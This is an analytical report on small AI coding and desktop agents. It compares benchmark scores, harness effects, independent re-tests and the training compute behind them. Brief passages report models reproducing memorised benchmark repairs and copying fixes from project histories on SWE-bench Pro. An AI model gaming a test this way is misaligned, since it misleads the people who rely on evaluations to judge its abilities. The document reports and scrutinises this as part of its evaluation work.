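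Some evidence suggests that newer base models contribute a lot. In the SoftwareGym tests, the general model Qwen3.5-9B solved 41.4% of the OSWorld tasks within three attempts before Jin and colleagues trained it. OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, older models of similar size with specialised training, solved 35.3% and 33.2%. However, Alibaba presented Qwen3.5 as a model for agents, so its original training may well have included the kind of trajectories that the older models' developers had to collect themselves. It has therefore become hard to distinguish a base model from an agent.

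SERA contains the only direct comparison of base models trained on the same data, and the newer model scored lower. Trained on SWE-smith's trajectories, Qwen2.5-32B scored 32.6%, while the later Qwen3-32B scored 25.3%, hardly better than with no extra training. Shen and colleagues suspect that SWE-smith's designers had unintentionally tuned their method to the older family. Qwen3-32B scored 49.5% when trained on SERA's own data. In this case, the whole improvement from 32.6% to 49.5% came from the trajectories, their teacher and their number, and none of it from the newer base model. It is unknown whether SERA's data would have helped Qwen2.5-32B as much, because the team lacked the resources to try its method on other base models.

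## Independent tests, harder benchmarks and everyday use

Outsiders have re-tested only a few of the small agents. One of their scores is within half a point of the developer's, but others are far lower. The harness seems to be the main cause of these gaps, because a developer can fit it to its own model and a user usually can't. Small models that have almost caught up with the best large ones on SWE-bench Verified still trail them by 15 to 30 points on newer, harder benchmarks.

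### The same model in another harness

The official SWE-bench site tests every model in one command-line harness, mini-SWE-agent. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the site's new results because the labs that built the models had not measured them. He added that using one prompt for every model is fair but does not show how much a better harness could improve the scores.

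Strong large models lose little on the official site. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, about a point below the lowest of the Qwen Team's results for it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 70.8%, in the middle of its range. Some other open-weight models lose a great deal. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that Devstral Small 2 scores 68.0% in Mistral AI's harness and 56.4% on the official site. For gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, the figures are 62.4% and 26%. Devstral Small 2 therefore passes the 60% line in Mistral AI's harness but misses it on the official site.

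These comparisons change the harness along with other settings. *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, by a developer writing as itayinbarr, compares two harnesses using the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, stored at about 4 bits per parameter and run on a laptop. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the model solved 19.1% in Aider, an established coding harness, and 45.6% in little-coder, which itayinbarr designed for small models. Both figures allow a second attempt after the model has seen which tests failed. On first attempts alone, the model solved 37.6% in little-coder, almost double its two-attempt score in Aider.

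Little-coder prevents or corrects several common model errors. It blocks attempts to overwrite an existing file and directs the model to edit the file instead. This happened on about 57% of the exercises. It also cuts off reasoning after 2,048 tokens, repairs malformed tool calls and stops repetitive loops. However, it gives the model up to 20 turns and short notes on relevant algorithms, so part of the gain comes from extra help and computation. Since itayinbarr did not switch the features off one at a time, nobody knows which mattered, or whether any would raise a score on SWE-bench.

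A model that works in only one harness also has a flaw of its own. In *Aligning to What?*, the Chinese developer MiniMax says that a development version of its M2 model did very well on tests but got much worse after a small change, such as a different harness. MiniMax had trained it on a wide range of tools but had not varied the instructions, the environment or the tools' responses enough. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, lost little performance in an unfamiliar harness.

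### How Mavrin reproduced OpenAI's score

OpenAI reported 60.7% for gpt-oss-20b without publishing the harness or describing most of the tools behind the figure. Mavrin worked out the missing details, starting from the public logs of gpt-oss-120b on the official site. In those logs, the model had called a tool named `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. Mavrin concluded that these apparent hallucinations arose because OpenAI had trained the model with a tool of that name, and that the model kept calling it to edit files.

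To find the other tools, he gave gpt-oss-20b tasks with no tools defined and recorded what it tried to call. He also asked it to list its tools, and it gave more than 170 names. Most were made up, so he trusted only those it also called while working. That left a command runner and tools for listing a folder, searching, opening a file and applying an edit.

The model's tool use also depended on where the harness described these tools. OpenAI's documentation puts the descriptions in the developer message, which holds the task instructions, but the model did not use the tools reliably with that placement. After Mavrin moved the descriptions to the system message, which comes first, the model called the folder-listing tool 98.6% of the time on prompts about exploring a project, compared with 29.4% when he had defined no tools.

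Mavrin also changed the message format. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on Harmony, a format that keeps reasoning, tool calls and final answers in separate channels. Most programs that run the models translate between Harmony and a more common chat format, and the translation can distort what the model writes. His harness uses Harmony throughout and lets the model retry a malformed call up to ten times.

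With these changes, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at its high reasoning setting and 53.3% at the medium setting, where OpenAI had reported 53.2%. The medium result is better evidence because, at the high setting, Mavrin restarted runs that overflowed the model's 128,000-token context until they reached an answer, so some problems got more than one attempt. He did not test the tools and the format separately. He did not run gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench either, so his view that the harness explains that model's whole 36-point gap is a plausible extrapolation.

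The first entry at 60% in the record of small coding agents is therefore better supported than it looked, although Mavrin's error range is 56.2% to 64.8%. His finding also weakens the near-tie between mini-coder-4b and gpt-oss-120b in Olmedo's published results. The small model had trained in the command-line harness used for the test, while the OpenAI model had to work without the tools it was built to use. The near-tie shows how the two models compare in that harness, but it is weak evidence of which is the more capable programmer.

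### A 4-billion-parameter agent on a 32-gigabyte Mac

In August 2026, Halloran independently tested Nanbeige4.2-3B, the smallest model with a reported score above 60%. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (Halloran, 2026) describes five bugs in the released files, found while trying to run the model on an Apple M2 Max computer with 32 GB of memory. One bug stopped the model from loading on any machine with the current version of Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for running such models. Another erased information about token order, so the model wrote fluent but incoherent text without giving an error message.

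After Halloran fixed the bugs, the model still ran out of memory on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The step that relates tokens to one another needs working memory that grows with the square of the prompt's length, and sending the data through the layers twice made this worse. He had the model process prompts in pieces of 256 tokens, which raised the longest workable prompt from 4,096 to 11,231 tokens.

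Tool use was also fragile. Any system message a user supplied replaced the lab's own instructions for calling tools. Restoring the same instructions did not help, because the software added two line breaks after them, which was enough to spoil responses that contained several calls. Halloran found a workaround and ran two small tests, one on MCPMark, which gives an agent real multi-step tasks (here with files), and one on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which checks single responses for the right tool calls.

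| Test | Passed | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| MCPMark, easy file tasks | 3 of 10 | Out of memory (6), out of time (1) |
| One call, one function available | 19 of 30 | Wrong number of calls |
| One call, several functions available | 13 of 30 | Wrong number of calls |
| Several calls to the same function | 1 of 30 | Wrong number of calls |
| Several calls to different functions | 9 of 30 | Wrong number of calls |
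| No suitable function, so no call | 30 of 30 | None |

Halloran's summary calls the model near-perfect at single calls, but his own results put it at 63% on the simplest kind.

The MCPMark score mostly reflects the computer's lack of memory, which caused six of the seven failures. Any of those six might have passed on a larger machine. Even without that problem, three passes out of ten would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The failure on parallel calls (several calls in one response) is more informative, because each test needs only one short response, so memory plays no part. With 1 pass in 30, the true rate in this set-up is very unlikely to be above 17%.

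That weakness may still come more from the set-up than from the model. Halloran did not repeat the tests in the lab's own software, and he cites a report from llama.cpp, another program for running models locally, that the model put a stray space in about a quarter of its tool calls. A coding agent can also work with one command at a time. His results therefore neither support nor contradict the 63.6% on SWE-bench Verified. An independent SWE-bench run on a server with plenty of memory would test that score, but nobody appears to have published one. Halloran did establish that someone who downloaded the model and ran it in the standard library would have needed expert repairs to get a working agent.

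### Flawed tests and remembered answers

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

The most common flaw was a test that passed only one way of writing the repair. In one problem from the code checker Pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Other tests check for behavior that the description doesn't mention. For example, one SymPy problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

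An agent that failed all 82 flawed problems could score at most about 84%. This limit hardly affects the 20%, 40% and 60% thresholds, but it helps explain why scores for models of 24 to 32 billion parameters rose more slowly as they approached 80%.

OpenAI's second finding is more serious for the size trend. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In a problem from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests required the parameter `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. Each could reproduce details of some repairs or descriptions that it should never have seen.

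Later models have usually trained on more text and had more chances to see the answers, so some of the rise in small models' scores could come from memorization. Nobody has measured how much, since OpenAI probed no small open-weight models. A small model probably has less room to store exact repairs than a large one, but it can also pick up details that a teacher model memorized by training on the teacher's trajectories. GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious solutions account for 6 points on the benchmark, which gives some idea of the size of the effect for that model, although memorization may also have helped it with ordinary problems.

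Memorisation in pre-training can't explain the whole trend. Shen and colleagues doubled Qwen3-32B's score without changing the base model, so what it had memorised in pre-training stayed the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in discrediting a test on which open-weight rivals look good. The warning is fair, but OpenAI published examples of repairs that models had memorised, including one from its own model, and anyone can compare them with the originals.

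### Small and large models on newer coding tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. If all of those were impossible to pass, no model could score above about 70%, so the leading models must be passing some of them. Some tests accept incomplete repairs, and memory or lucky guesses may explain other passes. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%.

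The research company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Such copying is a possible but unproven reason for Nanbeige4.2-3B's puzzling lead over much larger models on this benchmark. Small models' scores on SWE-bench Pro, including 61.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

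DeepSWE avoids some of these problems. The company Datacurve wrote its tasks from scratch, so models cannot memorise or copy a fix from the projects' histories. The tasks cover 91 projects in five languages. According to *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, the instructions are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code. The tests check what the software does, however the agent wrote it. Every model on the public leaderboard runs in mini-SWE-agent. According to Epoch AI, each configuration attempts the full set four times, and the leaderboard reports the average. Since June 2026, version 1.1 has graded each finished change in a clean environment.

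The table compares models of 26 and 27 billion parameters with larger ones on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. The scores for Beam, from the American company Reflection AI, and for the models listed below it come from Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 | Not given | 48.2% |
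| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 73.0% | 42.2% |
| Beam | 501 | 80.1% | 44.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 | 81.0% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Not given | 88.3% | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given | 90.6% | 74.2% |

On DeepSWE, the two small models match models 20 to 30 times their size, so a shortage of parameters does not explain why Beam and GLM-5.2 score no higher than 44%. But Inkling 2 Mini is 26 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the best result listed in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* is higher still, at 79.0%. The harder test shows a gap that was no longer visible on SWE-bench Verified.

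These scores also need independent confirmation. The Russian technology site iXBT stresses in *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) that Inkling 2 Mini's results come from Thinking Machines Lab itself. The lab acknowledges that larger models do better on some hard reasoning tasks and that Inkling 2 Mini is a poor choice for long conversations with many simultaneous instructions.

Small models are improving on DeepSWE too. In Datacurve's table from May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model listed, at 24%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 8%. Six months later, the reported score for Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters, was twice that of Kimi K2.6. The change in grading makes the comparison inexact, but a doubling is large enough to suggest real progress. Inkling 2 Mini's score falls between those of two closed models in the May table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 54%. On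 this test, the best small open-weight model was roughly six months to a year behind the closed models.

### Desktop tasks with hundreds of steps

OSWorld 2.0 replaces the earlier benchmark's short desktop tasks with 108 long ones that can take hundreds of steps. The best evidence on small models comes from SFR-CUA, an internal Salesforce agent with 31 billion parameters. It scored 66.9% on OSWorld-Verified and 7.6% on OSWorld 2.0, according to the announcement of *StateAct*, a new harness for computer use.

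Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger closed model, also dropped, from 80.9% on the old test to 20.6% on the new one, or 54.8% with partial credit. The announcement does not specify whether the small model's 7.6% includes partial credit. If it does not, the small model trails Claude by about 13 points on the new test, close to the 14-point gap on the old one. If it does, the gap grew from about 14 points to 47.

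SFR-CUA's 7.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is probably a partial-credit score. In the StateAct harness, its score rises to 43.2%. That can't be the share of tasks fully completed, because the developers also claim a record for Claude with 26.9% fully completed. The 7.6% is presumably on the same scale as the 43.2%.

In StateAct, the main agent reads and changes files, application data and web pages through code. It calls a helper to use the mouse and screen only when it has to, in about 1% of its steps. It also hands parts of the task to fresh copies of itself, so that no single copy has to keep track of hundreds of steps. A separate check at the end looks for missing or unsaved results.

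| Model in the StateAct harness | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-CUA (31 billion) | 81.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 61.6% |

This is the most useful comparison between an old test and a new one, because one team ran both models in the same harness. The two models are level on the short tasks, but the small one is 18 points behind on the long ones. The harness also recovered most of what SFR-CUA had lost on the new test, so that model's weakness was largely in managing long tasks through the screen. Salesforce has not released the model, so outsiders can't check the result.

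### Fixed tasks and moving targets

A common reading of the record is that the model size needed for a fixed task keeps falling while the tasks people care about keep getting harder. These results support the first part well. On both SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, a small model can reach a score that required a very large model the year before, and the DeepSWE gains can be explained without leaked answers.

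Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number. In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, one point behind GLM-5.2 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The same model scored 34 on a later version of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro*) because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Raschka already refers to a version 5.0 of the index.

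But benchmark designers look for tasks that the best models fail, and they retire the ones that every model passes. New tests will therefore always make small models look far behind, however well those models do the work people need done. Fixing a bug that takes a developer fifteen minutes is as useful in 2026 as it was in 2024. The falling size is a real gain for someone with a backlog of such bugs, and the 26-point gap on DeepSWE doesn't matter to them. The small models of late 2026 are still clearly worse at building large features and at desktop tasks of several hundred steps.

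### Running a coding agent on one's own computer

By November 2026, Microsoft was offering a local coding agent as a supported product. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) describes how a developer can run Qwen3.8-27B on a graphics card and connect it to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The code never leaves the machine, and the agent works without an internet connection. To speed up the agent, a much smaller model predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The software also saves the results of processing earlier text, so it doesn't have to reread a project for every request.

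At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 18 gigabytes. A 24-gigabyte card then has room for a context of up to 64,000 tokens, and cards with 32 gigabytes or more can hold longer contexts, up to the model's limit of 262,000. Most of the remaining memory holds intermediate results that the model stores for every token in the session, so memory use grows as the agent opens files and runs tests. OpenAI claims that gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes. Mavrin points out that this is enough to load the model, but that coding sessions often need contexts of 128,000 tokens or more.

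A shorter context can reduce accuracy, as it did for Devstral Small 2 in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Meswani quotes the Qwen Team's published benchmark scores for Qwen3.8-27B, so a developer with a 24-gigabyte card should expect somewhat lower scores.

Small models can still be expensive to run. At its highest reasoning setting, Qwen3.8-27B costs 82 cents per task, according to Artificial Analysis, compared with 5 cents for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scores 8 points lower on the index. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, and high reasoning settings produce a lot of tokens. Someone who already owns the graphics card pays mainly for electricity, but also has to wait for the output.

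Reports from individual users are anecdotes, and few describe finished work. Willison called Qwen3.8-27B "truly astonishing", but he was reacting to its index score. In a demonstration of its own choosing, Thinking Machines Lab showed Inkling 2 Mini building a working flight simulator in a few minutes on a MacBook Pro with no internet connection. In itayinbarr's tests on a gaming-class laptop, the 9-billion-parameter model took about three minutes for an exercise it solved and eight for one it failed, and more than half of the total time went on failures. In some other runs, which itayinbarr discarded, the program serving the model crashed partway through and the results got worse after it restarted. Mavrin suspects that mismatched harnesses are one reason some small models with impressive published scores have found few users.

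## How much training compute the small agents took

Coding agents shrank by more than half between 2023 and 2026, but training them did not take less compute. SWE-Llama 13B took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and solved almost nothing. Nanbeige4.2-3B has less than a third as many parameters but took about 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much. Developers now get more skill from a given amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 60% on SWE-bench Verified with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, not far above SWE-Llama's total.

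### Fewer parameters, more text

SWE-Llama 13B builds on Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the Python version of Code Llama on roughly 600 billion more. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, is therefore 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (2.6 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Qwen3-1.7B, the likely base of mini-coder-1.7b, has 1.7 billion parameters. The Qwen Team reports 36 trillion training tokens for the Qwen3 family. If Qwen3-1.7B trained on all of them, its training took 6 × (1.7 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

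*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* describes a model with 3 billion non-embedding parameters trained on 28 trillion tokens. The model runs each token through its layers twice, which doubles the training compute from 5 × 10²³ FLOP to about 10²⁴. An earlier model of the same size, described in the lab's *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), was trained on 23 trillion tokens with a single pass through its layers, which comes to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half as much.

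Code Llama was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, Nanbeige4.2-3B on about 9,300 and Qwen3-1.7B on about 21,000. These ratios are far above the most efficient one. In its 2022 Chinchilla experiments, DeepMind found that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at around 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model of about 90 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Developers use smaller models and more tokens because they train a model only once, but its parameters require memory and computation every time someone runs it.

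The table gives the formula's result for each agent's base model, using active parameters for mixture-of-experts models and the developers' rounded token counts. It excludes agent training, which adds very little compute in the cases where it can be estimated.

| Date | Agent | Parameters used per token × training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-Llama 13B | 13 billion × 2.6 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | 0.7% (original SWE-bench) |
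| Autumn 2024 | Lingma SWE-GPT 72B | 72 billion × 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 28.8% |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Not published | 3 × 10²³ | 60.7% |
| September 2025 | mini-coder-1.7b | 1.7 billion × 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 18.6% |
| September 2025 | mini-coder-4b | 4 billion × 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 26.8% |
| January 2026 | SERA-32B | 32 billion × 36 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ | 49.5% |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 3 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³, plus coding data | about 71% |
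| July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion × 28 trillion, twice | 10²⁴ | 63.6% |

The figure for gpt-oss-20b comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which says the model took about as much training compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The figure for Qwen3-Coder-Next assumes that its base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the number the Qwen Team gave for the general model with the same design. Training on additional coding data could make the actual total noticeably higher.

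Among agents scoring above 60%, the two that took the least compute to train are mixture-of-experts models with 3 to 4 billion active parameters. Each took about a third as much compute as Nanbeige4.2-3B, which needs far less memory to run. The smallest agent therefore didn't take the least compute to train, and the fall in model size is a poor guide to the minimum compute an agent needs.

SWE-Llama and gpt-oss-20b took similar amounts of compute to train, but SWE-Llama scored 0.7% and gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7%. SWE-Llama's crude test set-up explains some of that 60-point gap, but probably not most of it. Better training must have produced much of the difference.

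This result is still compatible with a fixed compute floor for a score of 60%, if that floor is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP or lower. SWE-Llama's training would then have used almost enough compute, but used it inefficiently.

### GPT-4 and the small models that caught up with it

In 2024, the SWE-agent harness running GPT-4 solved about 22% of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In September 2025, mini-coder-4b scored 26.8% with 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about 1/23 as much as GPT-4. The compute needed for a score at this level therefore fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year over the two and a half years after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 took more than 60 times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, which scored far higher.

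OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, and the tested agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version whose compute may have been quite different. GPT-4 was also a general model that OpenAI had not trained to repair software, so it was probably never a compute-efficient way to reach 22%. Lingma SWE-GPT 72B scored higher in autumn 2024 with well under half as much compute.

Lingma is a better starting point because the Qwen Team has published token counts for the base models of both Lingma and mini-coder-4b. Training compute fell ninefold in about eleven months, from 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Lingma to 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP for mini-coder-4b, a rate of about elevenfold per year. The two models' scores are within sampling error of each other. But the rate is based on only two models, run in different harnesses, and mini-coder-4b had a strong teacher model.

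### What the agent training cost

Turning a base model into an agent can take very little compute. Olmedo's trajectories contain 5.5 billion tokens. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on them once takes 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10⁹), or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is about 0.015% of the compute used to pre-train the base model.

The $2,000 version of SERA took Shen and colleagues 40 GPU-days, including data generation. That is about $2 per GPU-hour, a typical price for Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the project used H100s at an average of 40% of that speed, it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in total. The team estimates that reaching the same performance would have cost 26 times as much with SkyRL's reinforcement learning and 57 times as much with SWE-smith's method.

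Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara1.5-9B on 32 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for about four days. Each chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40% utilisation:

training compute ≈ 32 chips × 345,600 seconds × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 10²² FLOP

Training the 27-billion-parameter version took about five days on 64 chips, which works out to 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. It is three times the size of the smaller version and was trained on the same data, so using 2.5 times the compute is about right.

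Both figures may still be too high. For the 9-billion-parameter model, 10²² FLOP is enough to train on about 185 billion tokens, or about 95,000 for each of the roughly 1.95 million examples in the training mix. An example with three screenshots and a text history is probably much shorter, so either the team trained on the data several times or the chips ran well below 40% of their top speed.

| Agent | Agent training (FLOP) | Pre-training of the base (FLOP) | Agent training as a share of pre-training |
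|---|---|---|---|
| mini-coder-4b | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.015% |
| SERA-32B, $2,000 version | 1.4 × 10²¹, with data generation | 7 × 10²⁴ | 0.02% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 10²² | 1.9 × 10²⁴, if Qwen3.5 trained on as many tokens as Qwen3 | 0.5% |

Starting from a published base model therefore takes a few hundred to several thousand times less compute than training from scratch. These three agents learned by imitation, though, and a long course of reinforcement learning would take more compute because the model has to generate its own attempts throughout training.

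### Whose compute counts in distillation

All of these totals leave out the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Considered alone, DistilBERT is about 33 times cheaper than BERT. But the first one could not exist without BERT, so producing it took 103% of BERT's compute. A fair share for each student depends on how many there are:

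compute per student = student's training + generating its data + teacher's training ÷ number of students

Excluding the compute used to generate data, ten students like DistilBERT would each account for compute equal to 13% of BERT's, and a hundred would each account for 4%.

Most of the terms can be estimated for mini-coder-4b. Its teacher, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, uses about 3.3 billion parameters per token. If the teacher trained on the same 36 trillion tokens as the rest of its family, its training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating text takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 in the training formula.

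| What the total includes | Added compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the 4-billion-parameter base | 8.6 × 10²³ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Agent training, one pass | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Generating the trajectories | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Training the teacher | 7 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Training the largest Qwen3 model | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is there because the Qwen Team trained its small Qwen3 models partly on outputs from its large ones, the largest of which uses 22 billion parameters per token. Generating the trajectories took almost no compute, even if many attempts failed, but including all the compute used to train the models that produced the data raises the total about sevenfold.

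The total for Fara1.5 would rise further. Its teacher, GPT-5.4, is a closed model with unknown training compute. If GPT-5.4 took only as much compute as GPT-4, that would still be about ten times what the pre-training of Fara1.5-9B took. OpenAI names no teacher for gpt-oss-20b, but it had much stronger models that could have taught it. The total for gpt-oss-20b, the lowest in the table of coding agents, may therefore also depend on the much larger compute used to train another model.

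Other models also generate some of the pre-training data. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* says that synthetic text, including textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and long worked solutions, made up 15% of the 23 trillion training tokens, or about 3.5 trillion. If a model with 30 billion active parameters generated all of it, that would have taken 2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹²), or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half as much as training the small model. The actual figure may be lower, since the lab repeated its best data, but it is still substantial.

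The total compute needed to produce an ability for the first time includes the compute used to train the teacher. A newcomer today doesn't need to repeat that training if the teacher is freely available, as it was for mini-coder and SERA. A newcomer who relies on GPT-5.4 needs access to it only while generating the data.

Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed to copy an ability but does not let anyone reach a new one with the same compute. This fits the experiments with small agents, in which no student beat its teacher on a whole benchmark. If that pattern holds, the compute needed for a given score can fall quickly after a larger model has reached it, but distillation alone can't reduce the compute needed to reach it first.

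### Better results from the same compute

Some reductions in compute come mainly from changes other than a stronger teacher, such as reordering the training data. For its earlier model, the Nanbeige lab tested two data orders by training a model with 1 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP for each run. One run mixed high-quality and medium-quality text evenly throughout the main phase. The other used the same text but saved part of the high-quality material for the end. This raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.1% to 34.3%, and improved scores on the five other tests by between 1 and 5 points.

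The lab then compared its finished 3-billion-parameter base model with Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning both on the same three data sets with the same settings. The Nanbeige model scored higher in 17 of 18 comparisons on mathematics, science and programming. By the formula, its pre-training took 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a quarter of the roughly 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B.

This is some of the best evidence here that the compute needed for a given skill falls, because the later stages of training were identical. However, the lab ran the comparison itself, and the tests used self-contained problems instead of agent tasks. The saving also depends partly on outside compute, because other models wrote the synthetic text and helped select the rest. Selection was a large part of the method. The lab rated text on 20 qualities, discarded tens of trillions of tokens, kept 12.5 trillion, and repeated the best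 6.5 trillion of those.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

Several groups have tried to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls across the whole field. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 analysis by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is that it falls by a factor of three each year. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023, relating performance to parameters, training data and time. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, expresses the same result as a halving every 8 months and cites earlier estimates of 9 and 16 months.

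Epoch AI gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times a year for this estimate, using updated data. The newsletter's writer, who worked on the original analysis, acknowledges that it covers only pre-training and assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could overstate the growth rate by a factor of up to nine, but could also understate it.

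Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure ability more broadly. They gave each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related capability to training compute:

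C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at four sizes with one recipe, averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

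The result depends heavily on k. With the value from the Llama 3.1 family alone, 0.12, the same rise in b would mean a twelvefold saving. Ho and colleagues also estimated b separately for each family's k, and got 4 and 5 times a year for the two older families and 20 for Llama 3.1, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50. They find the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but have no good reason to exclude it. They excluded the distilled models they could identify, because the compute of the final training run would understate the total compute needed to make them.

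*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. For each level on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it takes the first model to reach that level and every later model that did so with less compute than any before, then fits a line through their training compute over time. The median rate is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60-fold. The analysis includes distilled models, since a newcomer can learn from existing ones.

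The individual rates range from about 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 at another, because some lines are based on only two or three models. A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Without them, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that claim. The commenter still considered the estimate too high, because developers have more often trained newer models with popular benchmarks in mind, and many of these models reason at length before answering, which substitutes compute during use for training compute.

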